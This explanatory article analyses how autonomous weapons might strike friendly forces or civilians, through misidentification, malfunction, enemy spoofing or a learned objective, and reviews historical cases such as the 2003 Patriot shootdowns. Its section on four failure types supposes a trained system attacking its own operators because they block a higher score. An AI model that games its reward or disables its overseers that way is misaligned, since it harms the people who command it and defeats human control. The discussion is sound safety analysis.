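# Will autonomous weapons turn against their own side? The near-term risk and the longer-term concerns

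## What does it mean for an autonomous weapon to turn against its own side?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Armed forces have had some for decades, including landmines and the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Except for mines, most have operated under a crew's supervision and in places without civilians. That is changing as militaries put target-finding software into drones and missiles that travel to the enemy and search for targets. Such a weapon might hit the people who launched it, or bystanders.

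Most of the ways an autonomous weapon could turn against its own side are ordinary failures rather than the mutiny the phrase suggests. The weapon might mistake one vehicle for another because of a sensor reading, have a software fault, or receive a false signal from the enemy. Distinguishing these cases requires some vocabulary.

### Definitions, and why people dispute them

One of the two most common definitions of autonomous weapons comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape, weight or sound. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile",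 a general description such as the radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The ICRC stresses in its standing position on these weapons that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target. The user also does not know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC's definition covers mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and dive on a target) and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets heading for a tank.

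The other definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts even if an operator can override it. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against these weapons, noted that the 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks.

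The department contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, but one sent to destroy any tank of a certain model it comes across is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group. The directive does not cover mines, which is its clearest difference from the ICRC's approach.

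The two wordings are close, but people still argue about the definition, partly because it covers so much. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" and point out that, read literally, it includes a combat dog, or a propaganda chatbot that picks people online and sends them messages. Their second objection matters more for accidents. A definition based on what a weapon "can" do excludes a weapon that has broken down, so a rule that relies on that definition might stop applying just when the weapon malfunctions. They propose adding the words "if properly functioning".

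Other definitions of autonomy are stricter. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. Lundgren and Wood suspect, with good reason, that this definition served a political purpose. Their objection to a definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, which starts from an artificial agent that can change its own internal states, is less convincing. They argue that nobody could test such a self-altering weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so autonomous weapons would be unlawful by definition. But Taddeo and Blanchard make the ability to change the system's own rules optional, and much ordinary software changes its internal state and can still be tested.

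The argument matters because a definition decides what a treaty would forbid. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the countries in the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in November 2026 to spend two years working out an instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. By then the convention's expert group had settled on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons, which Lundgren and Wood quote, that requires the weapon to be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They object that even this definition covers a system that shoots down missiles, since the debris can kill people below. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous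 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has also exposed the lack of an agreed meaning.

The broad definition is more useful for judging whether a weapon will hit the wrong people. A device with no intelligence can kill its owners, and a stricter definition would exclude most such accidents.

### How much a person controls

Military writers describe human control in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. A remotely operated drone can work this way, with the operator making every decision about targets and force. For this reason, News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) warns against treating all military drones as autonomous weapons. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only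 interrupt it. The usual example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles approaching a ship while the crew watches. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or interrupt an attack, as with a landmine once soldiers have laid it.

These labels describe how people supervise a weapon, not how intelligent it is, and the same weapon can be labeled differently. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies Phalanx as out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react is so much weaker than the machine's. Under the Pentagon's definitions, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because the crew can stop it. Both descriptions are fair, since the crew has a stop button but may have only a few seconds to press it when a missile is approaching.

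In last-mile autonomy, a more limited arrangement, a person picks the target and software steers the drone through the final approach. Suppose a pilot marks a truck on the video feed. If jamming or a hill cuts the radio link as the drone nears the ground, the software keeps it heading for the truck until impact. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) associate the technique with systems that have only limited autonomy or that lose contact with their operators. Last-mile autonomy does not make a drone an autonomous weapon under either of the main definitions. Under the ICRC's definition, locking on to a target that someone has already chosen is not enough, and the US Department of Defense lists this kind of homing guidance under semi-autonomous weapons.

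The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not sharp, though. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category also includes missiles that lock on only after launch. Their crews rely on tactics to make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. If another vehicle has driven into view, the missile may home in on that instead. If a drone's software loses the marked truck and searches for another, the drone has started to select its own targets, even if its makers call it semi-autonomous.

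A defensive system, such as Phalanx, protects a ship, base or area. An offensive autonomous weapon goes out to find and attack targets, as Israel's Harpy does when it loiters in search of enemy radars and dives on them. Lundgren and Wood doubt that the two can be clearly separated, since so much depends on use, but they accept mobility as a rough guide. The distinction matters in practice because the Pentagon's directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than people from the senior review it otherwise requires.

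Defensive and offensive autonomous weapons pose different risks to their own side. A defensive gun stays among friendly forces, so the danger is to a friendly aircraft or boat that comes within its range. An offensive weapon travels away from its crew and may meet people the crew did not know were there. The ICRC finds that militaries mostly use autonomous weapons under the safer conditions: nearly all have a supervisor who can step in, many are fixed in place, and most attack objects such as missiles and radars. It also finds that militaries are loosening these limits.

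### Four ways of hitting the wrong side

"The weapon turned on its own side" could describe any of four events.

1. The weapon mistakes a friend for an enemy. Every part works as its makers intended, but the readings from a friendly vehicle or soldier match the target profile. Two armies that drive the same model of tank make this easy.
2. The weapon malfunctions. A sensor fails or the code contains an error, and the weapon strikes at random or keeps firing.
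3. An enemy takes the weapon over or deceives it. To take it over, the enemy has to gain control, for instance by breaking into the software or tampering with parts before delivery. Deception leaves the owners in charge on paper. The enemy sets out decoys, or feeds the weapon false signals that it processes as real ones (spoofing).
4. The weapon attacks its operators because that serves an objective it learned in training. If a system earned its training score from destroyed targets, and its operators sometimes called off attacks, disabling the operators might raise the score.

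The Pentagon's definition of a "failure" includes most of the causes behind the first three: human error, malfunctions, coding errors, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list doesn't mention a learned objective, but it is open-ended, and the directive calls for testing for "unanticipated emergent behavior".

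Some real cases will fit more than one category. A decoy works by causing a mistaken identification, and a coding error may let an intruder in. The categories are still useful because they call for different remedies. Better image recognition, for example, will not stop an enemy who has stolen the control codes.

Armed forces guard against the first event with identification friend or foe (IFF), the equipment and procedures by which a weapon or its crew recognises its own side. In electronic IFF, an interrogator on the ground or on a ship or aircraft transmits a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. Modern military sets encrypt the reply so that an enemy cannot easily imitate it. A valid reply identifies the aircraft as friendly. The lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because it may be a friendly aircraft with a broken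 transponder or an outdated code, or a civilian one that cannot answer a military challenge. Crews therefore also consider speed, heading, radar signature and whether the aircraft is keeping to an agreed safe corridor. Most foot soldiers, trucks and small drones carry no transponder, so recognising them depends on appearance, reported positions and rules about who may be where. A crew that gets no reply can decide to wait, but for an autonomous weapon somebody has to decide beforehand what the software does in that case.

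Unintended attacks on civilians belong to the same question as unintended attacks on friendly troops. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" covers force against any people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The same faults also endanger both groups. A target profile loose enough to match a friendly truck will match a farmer's truck, and a gun that fires at random can hit anyone nearby. When a commander deliberately sends a weapon against civilians, the weapon has not failed, because it is doing what its user wants. The attack may still be a war crime, and autonomous weapons may make such crimes easier to commit.

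Intention is harder to establish when the user chooses a target profile, an area and a period of time rather than a particular target. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make within those limits would be lawful. If a commander skips that step and releases a weapon where civilian vehicles obviously fit the profile, strikes on those vehicles are foreseeable, even though the commander did not aim at civilians. They still count as unintended engagements, but much of the blame falls on the commander.

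Of the four events, only the attack in pursuit of a learned objective needs advanced AI. A landmine can kill a friendly soldier without containing a computer, ordinary software has bugs, and a false navigation signal can mislead a receiver without AI. AI can make these three events harder to foresee, and the ICRC is particularly worried about machine learning whose workings the user cannot understand, predict or explain.

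An attack on the operators in pursuit of a goal requires much more. The system must have acquired an objective through training, be able to take actions that harm its operators, and in some way register that they are keeping it from a higher score. How advanced it must be is debatable, because trial-and-error training in a simulator might reward such an attack even if the software does not really understand who the operators are. *Warfare* distinguishes a hypothetical class of machines with something like moral agency and notes that none exists, but a system could attack its operators in pursuit of a score without moral agency or free will.

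"Near term" here means the years to about 2030. "Longer term" means the period after that, or after much more capable AI arrives, if that happens sooner. A date alone would put the fourth event in the wrong period if AI advanced faster than expected.

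## Why would such a weapon attack the wrong target?

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target even if no enemy has interfered with it and its training went as planned. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, explains how this can happen and why the results could be worse than when a person approves each attack. The study assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions and examines what happens in the rest.

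Risk in this account is the average harm to expect from a weapon, calculated as the probability that it fails multiplied by the harm a failure would cause. People reduce the probability by predicting where the weapon will misbehave and not using it there. They limit the harm by stepping in once it misbehaves, which is much harder if the weapon can fire again without a person's approval.

Scharre measures the consequences of a failure by "damage potential", the harm the weapon can do before someone corrects it or it runs out of ammunition. This depends on how heavily armed the weapon is, what it attacks, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people need to notice the fault and stop it. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a far higher damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both operate without supervision.

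### The same fault in three weapons

Scharre works through what would happen if three weapons that attack radars used the same sensor and recognition software, and a fault made the software classify friendly radars as hostile.

The American HARM missile homes in on radar signals. It flies for about four and a half minutes and is useful only if a crew fires it at a known or likely radar. A friendly radar is in danger only if it lies in the small area that the missile's sensor covers during its flight. If the missile hits a friendly radar, the crew can stop firing.

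Israel's Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is much more likely to come across a friendly radar than a weapon that searches a smaller area for less time. Each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, because it carries a single warhead and destroys itself in the attack. The crew can stop launching more but may be unable to call back those already in the air.

The third weapon, a reusable autonomous drone, was hypothetical in 2016. It would carry several missiles, stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and perhaps range over thousands of miles. With this fault, it could attack one friendly radar after another until it had no missiles left. If the drone had to radio a person for approval before each shot, that person might approve one bad shot but could then refuse the rest, which would reduce the potential damage to about that of the HARM.

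The software is equally bad in all these weapons, so the difference in harm comes from how long they search, how far they travel and how many times they can fire. They also differ in what the crew can judge at launch. Before firing a HARM, a crew can check whether the target radar is in a town, but before launching a Harpy, it can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable.

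Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon always has a higher damage potential than its semi-autonomous equivalent. This is convincing when both weapons carry the same arms, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. A small attack drone with one warhead resembles the Harpy more than the reusable drone, and one failure might destroy one truck. Many drones would have to fail together to cause serious harm.

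### Where the faults come from

The simplest cause is a programming mistake. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even at those low rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would never matter. NASA got the errors in the space shuttle's code down to zero, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and the work took teams of engineers.

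Parts that work correctly on their own can also fail in combination. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The designers obviously knew about the date line, but their tests had not shown what the software would do there. The US Air Force's chief scientist's office acknowledged in 2015 that nobody can test every combination, because complex software can be in too many states. Using machines from different makers together adds combinations that no maker would encounter when testing its own products. Reuters reported that in a US Navy trial off California in July 2025, one company's drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a rival company's boat smashed into it and vaulted over its deck.

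Weapons that recognise targets by machine learning have a further weakness. The software learns what a tank looks like from many labelled images, adjusting its internal settings until its output matches the labels. It then does well on similar images but may do badly on others. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising surface-to-surface missiles, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had performed well in perfect conditions. Its first data came from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant. When the testers switched to a sensor that looked almost straight down for several missiles, the program was right only about 25 percent of the time.

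Developers of driverless cars deal with this problem by collecting more pictures, which is easy for pedestrians but hard for Russian and Chinese missiles. Militaries therefore turn to artificial images, which help mainly with the variations that somebody thought to include. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the data developers use to build and check a system. Enemies also change their camouflage. Recognition software therefore needs continuous updates from the battlefield to stay accurate, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the think tank CSIS.

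Having the weapon hold fire when the software's confidence is low won't prevent errors the software makes with high confidence. In the Air Force test, the program's reported confidence was 90 percent, but it was right about a quarter of the time. A typical classifier divides its confidence among the categories in its training data. The shares add up to 100 percent even when the image shows something outside those categories, and nearly all of the confidence may go to one wrong category.

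Scharre describes an extreme case from 2015. Researchers gave neural networks, the layered programs behind most image recognition, pictures that look to people like static or wavy lines. The networks classified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. A crew can learn to expect mistakes a person might make, such as confusing two similar trucks in fog, but it is much less likely to foresee a mistake like this.

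These results are old, and today's networks recognise far more, so they are a poor guide to how often a current drone makes mistakes. Designers can also add a separate check for unfamiliar images, but they can test it only on the unfamiliar images they think of, and the enemy will be looking for others.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Engineers can correct any of these faults once they know about it, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems they will never find them all in time. His theory of "normal accidents", as Scharre recounts it, applies to systems that are both complex, meaning that the parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before anyone can respond. Such accidents are normal because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

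The textbook example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

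Small failures could combine in the same way around an autonomous weapon. A friendly unit might move without reporting it while jamming delays the update to a drone's map and mud covers the markings on the unit's vehicles. Any one of these failures might be harmless alone. Scharre treats the 2003 shootdowns of two friendly aircraft by American Patriot missile batteries as normal accidents. He also argues that having a person approve each shot loosens the coupling, since one bad attack no longer leads straight to the next.

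Perrow's theory is less useful for forecasting because it gives no accident rate. Any event with a fixed chance of happening will happen eventually if people run the risk often enough, but without a rate, nobody can use the theory to predict whether a given type of drone will hit its own side in 2027 or in 2090.

A low failure rate can mislead when a weapon has many chances to fail. Scharre imagines a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friend in each encounter. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, there were millions of possible encounters between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft. At Scharre's rate, two million encounters would lead to about 200 attacks on the weapon's own side.

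Other researchers have replied to Perrow that some organisations run dangerous and complex systems with very few accidents. These high-reliability organisations train people intensively, think constantly about what might go wrong and study their near misses. Scharre's example is the US Navy's submarine service. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the loss of the USS *Thresher* in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The change is too large to dismiss, although some of it may reflect better submarines, as the earlier period goes back to the First World War.

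Scharre doubts that armed forces could copy this for autonomous weapons, because so many services and countries would have to meet the same standard. Cheap single-use drones are another obstacle because they destroy themselves along with much of the evidence of any fault, whereas a submarine returns to port and its crew has every reason to report its faults.

Organisations can also badly misjudge their own risks. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests the engineers were closer.

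### A thousand copies of one flaw

Copies of a drone normally run the same software, so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them. A shared flaw changes the risk even when the average number of failures stays the same, because many drones can fail at once.

Suppose an operation uses 1,000 drones, each with a 0.001 chance of attacking the wrong target, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the drones fail independently, because of a loose wire in one and a dirty lens in another, the expected number of failures is one. The chance that none fails is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. The chance of exactly one failure is also about 37 percent, and the chance of ten or more is roughly one in ten million. A commander could plan for these failures much as armies already plan for dud shells.

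Now suppose every drone has the same flaw, and some condition, such as a date or an unusual kind of camouflage, triggers it in one operation out of 1,000. The average is still one failure per operation, but all 1,000 drones fail in the same operation and none fail in the other 999. If they attack friendly forces, the result is what Scharre calls "mass fratricide".

A good record is weak evidence that an army's drones don't have this flaw. If each operation carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a mass failure, the army would have about a 61 percent chance of completing 500 operations without seeing one. If it flew one such operation every day, the chance of at least one mass failure within 1,000 days would be about 63 percent.

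Testing has the same weakness. If failures are independent, 3,000 flights without a wrong attack give about 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if the weapons share a flaw, 3,000 flights on one range in one week may reveal little more than a single flight would, because every flight meets the same conditions.

Scharre argues that people are different. They make mistakes, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. This is true when soldiers decide on the spot from what they see, but less so when they all rely on the same information. In February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reported that preliminary findings traced the strike to outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Another officer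 with the same intelligence might well have approved the same strike.

An army could reduce the danger by varying its software. Suppose it divides the 1,000 drones equally among ten programs, each with its own flaw and its own 0.001 chance of a trigger. The average stays at one failed drone per operation. The chance that something goes wrong rises to about 1 percent, but when it does, the army almost always loses control of 100 drones instead of 1,000.

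| Faults in 1,000 drones | Average failures per operation | Chance of any failure | Usual number that fail, if any do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 | 63% | 1 or 2 |
| Ten programs, each with a separate flaw | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| One program with one shared flaw | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

This works only if the programs really differ. Ten companies that train their software on the same photographs may produce ten programs that misclassify the same truck. The army would also have ten programs to maintain.

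Sending the drones in stages can lower both the average number of wrong attacks and the worst case. If the army sends 50 drones and holds back the other 950 until it has seen what they hit, a flaw that appears immediately causes at most 50 wrong attacks, and the average falls from 1 to 0.05. This fails if jamming prevents the army from seeing the results, or if the flaw appears only later or only when many drones fly together. It also gives up surprise and the advantage of attacking in large numbers, which may be the reason for having 1,000 drones. The army could release new software in stages too, but the faster the enemy changes its camouflage, the greater the pressure to update every drone at once.

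Single-use munitions limit the harm. A thousand of them can make at most 1,000 wrong attacks, whereas 1,000 reusable drones with four missiles each could make 4,000. But 1,000 wrong attacks is still a lot, so single use does much more to contain the failure of one drone than the failure of a fleet.

Also, not every failing drone would have friendly forces or civilians within reach. If only one in twenty did, a flaw in all 1,000 drones would cause about 50 wrong attacks. A flaw may also make weapons stop rather than fire. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a US Navy attempt to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025. Boats running the same autonomy software rejected their inputs and idled, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. The drifting boats were a hazard to other vessels, but they attacked nobody.

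Mass fratricide would therefore require many copies of a weapon in action at once, friendly forces within their reach, a flaw that leads the weapons to attack them, and no way to call the weapons off in time. An army that released a large autonomous swarm near its own lines could meet those conditions, but armies that launch drones one at a time do not.

### Would soldiers make fewer mistakes?

Soldiers also kill comrades and civilians by mistake, so a fair assessment has to compare their errors with those of autonomous weapons. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines will eventually behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He starts from the fact that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot out of fear, but a commander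 can have a robot wait and accept its loss if the figure turns out to be an enemy.

Robots could also carry better sensors and combine information from more sources before firing, without anger or panic. They need not discard unexpected evidence, as people under stress often do. Arkin says this human tendency probably contributed to the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship. He adds that robots might deter soldiers in their unit from committing crimes, because the robots could record what happens.

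He cites a 2006 US Army Surgeon General's report on soldiers and Marines in Iraq as evidence of how people behave. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking them or damaging Iraqi property unnecessarily. About 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. These answers are disturbing and leave plenty of room for improvement. But they concern misconduct and attitudes, not how often soldiers mistake a friend or a farmer for an enemy, and they contain no information about machines.

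The argument from self-sacrifice also fits a robot guarding a checkpoint better than it fits an attack drone. The drone does not fire in self-defence, and circling for a better look drains its battery and gives the enemy more time to shoot it down. Brookings reports a proposal by the analyst Larry Lewis for "tactical patience", in which an autonomous system moves closer to check whether a threat is real before it fires. That should reduce mistakes, but some machines would be lost and some targets missed, and a commander under pressure may not want to accept those losses.

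In the few available figures, people identify targets more accurately than AI, but the evidence is weak. Maven, an American system that helps military staff find targets, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. Air Force Times takes these numbers from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and image recognition can change a lot in two years. Maven is also not an autonomous weapon, and Wood and colleagues warn that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. The same caution applies to good results. CSIS finds that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times as likely to succeed, but better navigation does not make it more certain that the drone has the right target.

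Arkin and Scharre could both be right. Suppose soldiers make two wrong attacks in every 1,000, scattered over many days, while drones average one in 1,000 but make nearly all of theirs in rare mass failures. The drones would have the better average but would still expose an army to a disaster that soldiers would almost never cause. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, sets the threshold for accepting these weapons as fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers cause, but comparing averages alone would miss this danger.

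To find out whether autonomous weapons attack the wrong target more often than soldiers do, testers would have to give both the same targets under the same rules and in the same weather, with friendly vehicles, civilians and decoys among them. They would count wrong attacks for each enemy target hit, because a simple count of wrong attacks would favor a weapon that rarely fires. People who had no part in designing the weapons would choose the test conditions. The trials would also have to cover many places and seasons and use whole groups of drones, or a shared flaw could go unnoticed. Combat records could add to this evidence if somebody checks what each weapon hit, including the weapons that lost contact.

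The answer probably depends on the setting. *Robots and Respect* finds autonomous targeting ethically troubling but grants that the case for it in restricted domains is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. Scharre likewise accepts that militaries could lawfully use some autonomous weapons against military vehicles where there are no civilians, such as under the sea. A village with friendly troops on one side and farmers on the other is a much harder setting.

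Arkin himself lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that ethical autonomous robots were not a short-term goal for current conflicts. He favours a moratorium until developers can show that such weapons are safe and effective, and a ban if the weapons cannot reduce civilian harm. His case therefore supports only machines that have met these conditions, and armies may well field drones that have not.

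## How often have automated weapons already hit their own side?

Automated weapons have killed people on their own side since at least the Second World War. Nobody keeps a full count. Armed forces often classify their inquiries, so most public cases involve the loss of something hard to hide, such as an aircraft or a submarine. In some of these cases the weapon was autonomous, while in others a crew picked the target with a computer's help.

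| Year | What happened | Deaths | Main cause reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Torpedoes circle back and sink two US submarines, *Tullibee* and *Tang* | More than 150 | Steering failure |
| 1988 | The US cruiser *Vincennes* shoots down an Iranian airliner | 290 | Crew misread correct data |
| 1989 | A Phalanx gun hits the US ship *Iwo Jima* in an exercise | 1 | Gun kept firing at a falling target |
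| 1991 | A Phalanx gun hits the US battleship *Missouri* | 0 | Gun fired at a friendly decoy |
| 1996 | A Japanese Phalanx gun shoots down a US aircraft | 0 | Officer ordered fire too early |
| 2003 | US Patriot batteries shoot down two friendly jets | 3 | Misclassification, failed IFF, poor training |
| 2007 | A South African anti-aircraft gun fires on its own troops | 9 | Broken part |
| 2024 | The US cruiser *Gettysburg* shoots down a US jet | 0 | Captain's decision, faulty IFF and data link |
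| 2026 | Kuwaiti forces shoot down three US jets | 0 | Not published |

The Patriot shootdowns are the best evidence. Several inquiries examined them, and one published the numbers of friendly flights and enemy missiles, which makes it possible to estimate an error rate.

### Two jets over Iraq

The Patriot is an American air defence system with a radar, a control station for a small crew, and missile launchers. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. After Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, he led the laboratory's study of why they did so.

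According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's job during the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air defence role, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. US Patriot units engaged targets 11 times. Nine of these engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

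A British Tornado jet was returning to Kuwait on 23 March 2003 when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and launched in self-defence, killing both airmen. Investigators thought the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power.

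Commanders then wanted a second check before any further launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard failed on 2 April. According to Hawley's reconstruction, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired.

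The interceptor had its own seeker, which started searching as the interceptor neared its expected target. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker locked on to the F/A-18, which was nearby, and the pilot died.

This account differs slightly from Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), which says that the system misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for designing equipment around the people who use it.) The difference affects the remedy, because if the jet never produced the track, better software for telling jets from missiles might not have saved it. Someone would have had to realise that the missile did not exist, or that "ready" now meant "fire".

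An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that it had shot at an aircraft.

The Defense Science Board also counts a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired a HARM at it, the radar-homing missile in Scharre's comparison of three weapons. The missile killed nobody, and the damage was limited to one radar, as Scharre's account of damage potential would suggest.

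### "Undisciplined automation"

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, had asked how his branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team focused on that question and did not reinvestigate what each operator had done. Vane described the operators' working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

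The team traced the problem to what it called "undisciplined automation". Designers automate whatever they can, users adopt the result, and neither group thinks enough about how it changes the operator's job. The operator has to deal with whatever the machine cannot handle. For Patriot, nobody had worked out exactly what those tasks were, whether a person could do them, or how to train someone for them.

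Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been a threat, and its users would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and its rules could not reliably handle ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it therefore advised against using the automatic mode.

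That changed with the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard several anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army regarded the campaign as a triumph. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. Operational tests had found that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Hawley quotes a description of the branch's culture as one of "trusting the system without question".

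Crews therefore practised routines until they could perform them quickly, but rarely practised judging whether the computer was right. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He puts most of the blame on decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

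Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he was not a neutral judge of whether events had proved him right. The Defense Science Board's task force reached similar conclusions separately, although it put more weight on equipment. It found three faults:

- The Mode IV IFF system "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already exposed this, and the task force could not understand why nobody had fixed it.
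- Air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky. Patriot, radar planes and warships could not reliably exchange tracks or match them up, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but over Iraq nearly everything in the air was friendly.

The first two faults would have endangered the aircraft even if a person had made every decision, because a crew that gets no IFF reply and cannot contact its headquarters has little information to identify an aircraft with. But the automatic procedure left crews less time to notice that something was wrong, and their training gave them little reason to check for errors.

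After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval for each shot, even in self-defence. Getting that approval often takes longer than the time available to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley says the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm because no more missiles came, but many people might have died if the enemy had had more.

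The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight of firing decisions. But Hawley found that, as of 2017, the Army had not substantially lengthened their training.

### One flight in 20,000, or one engagement in five

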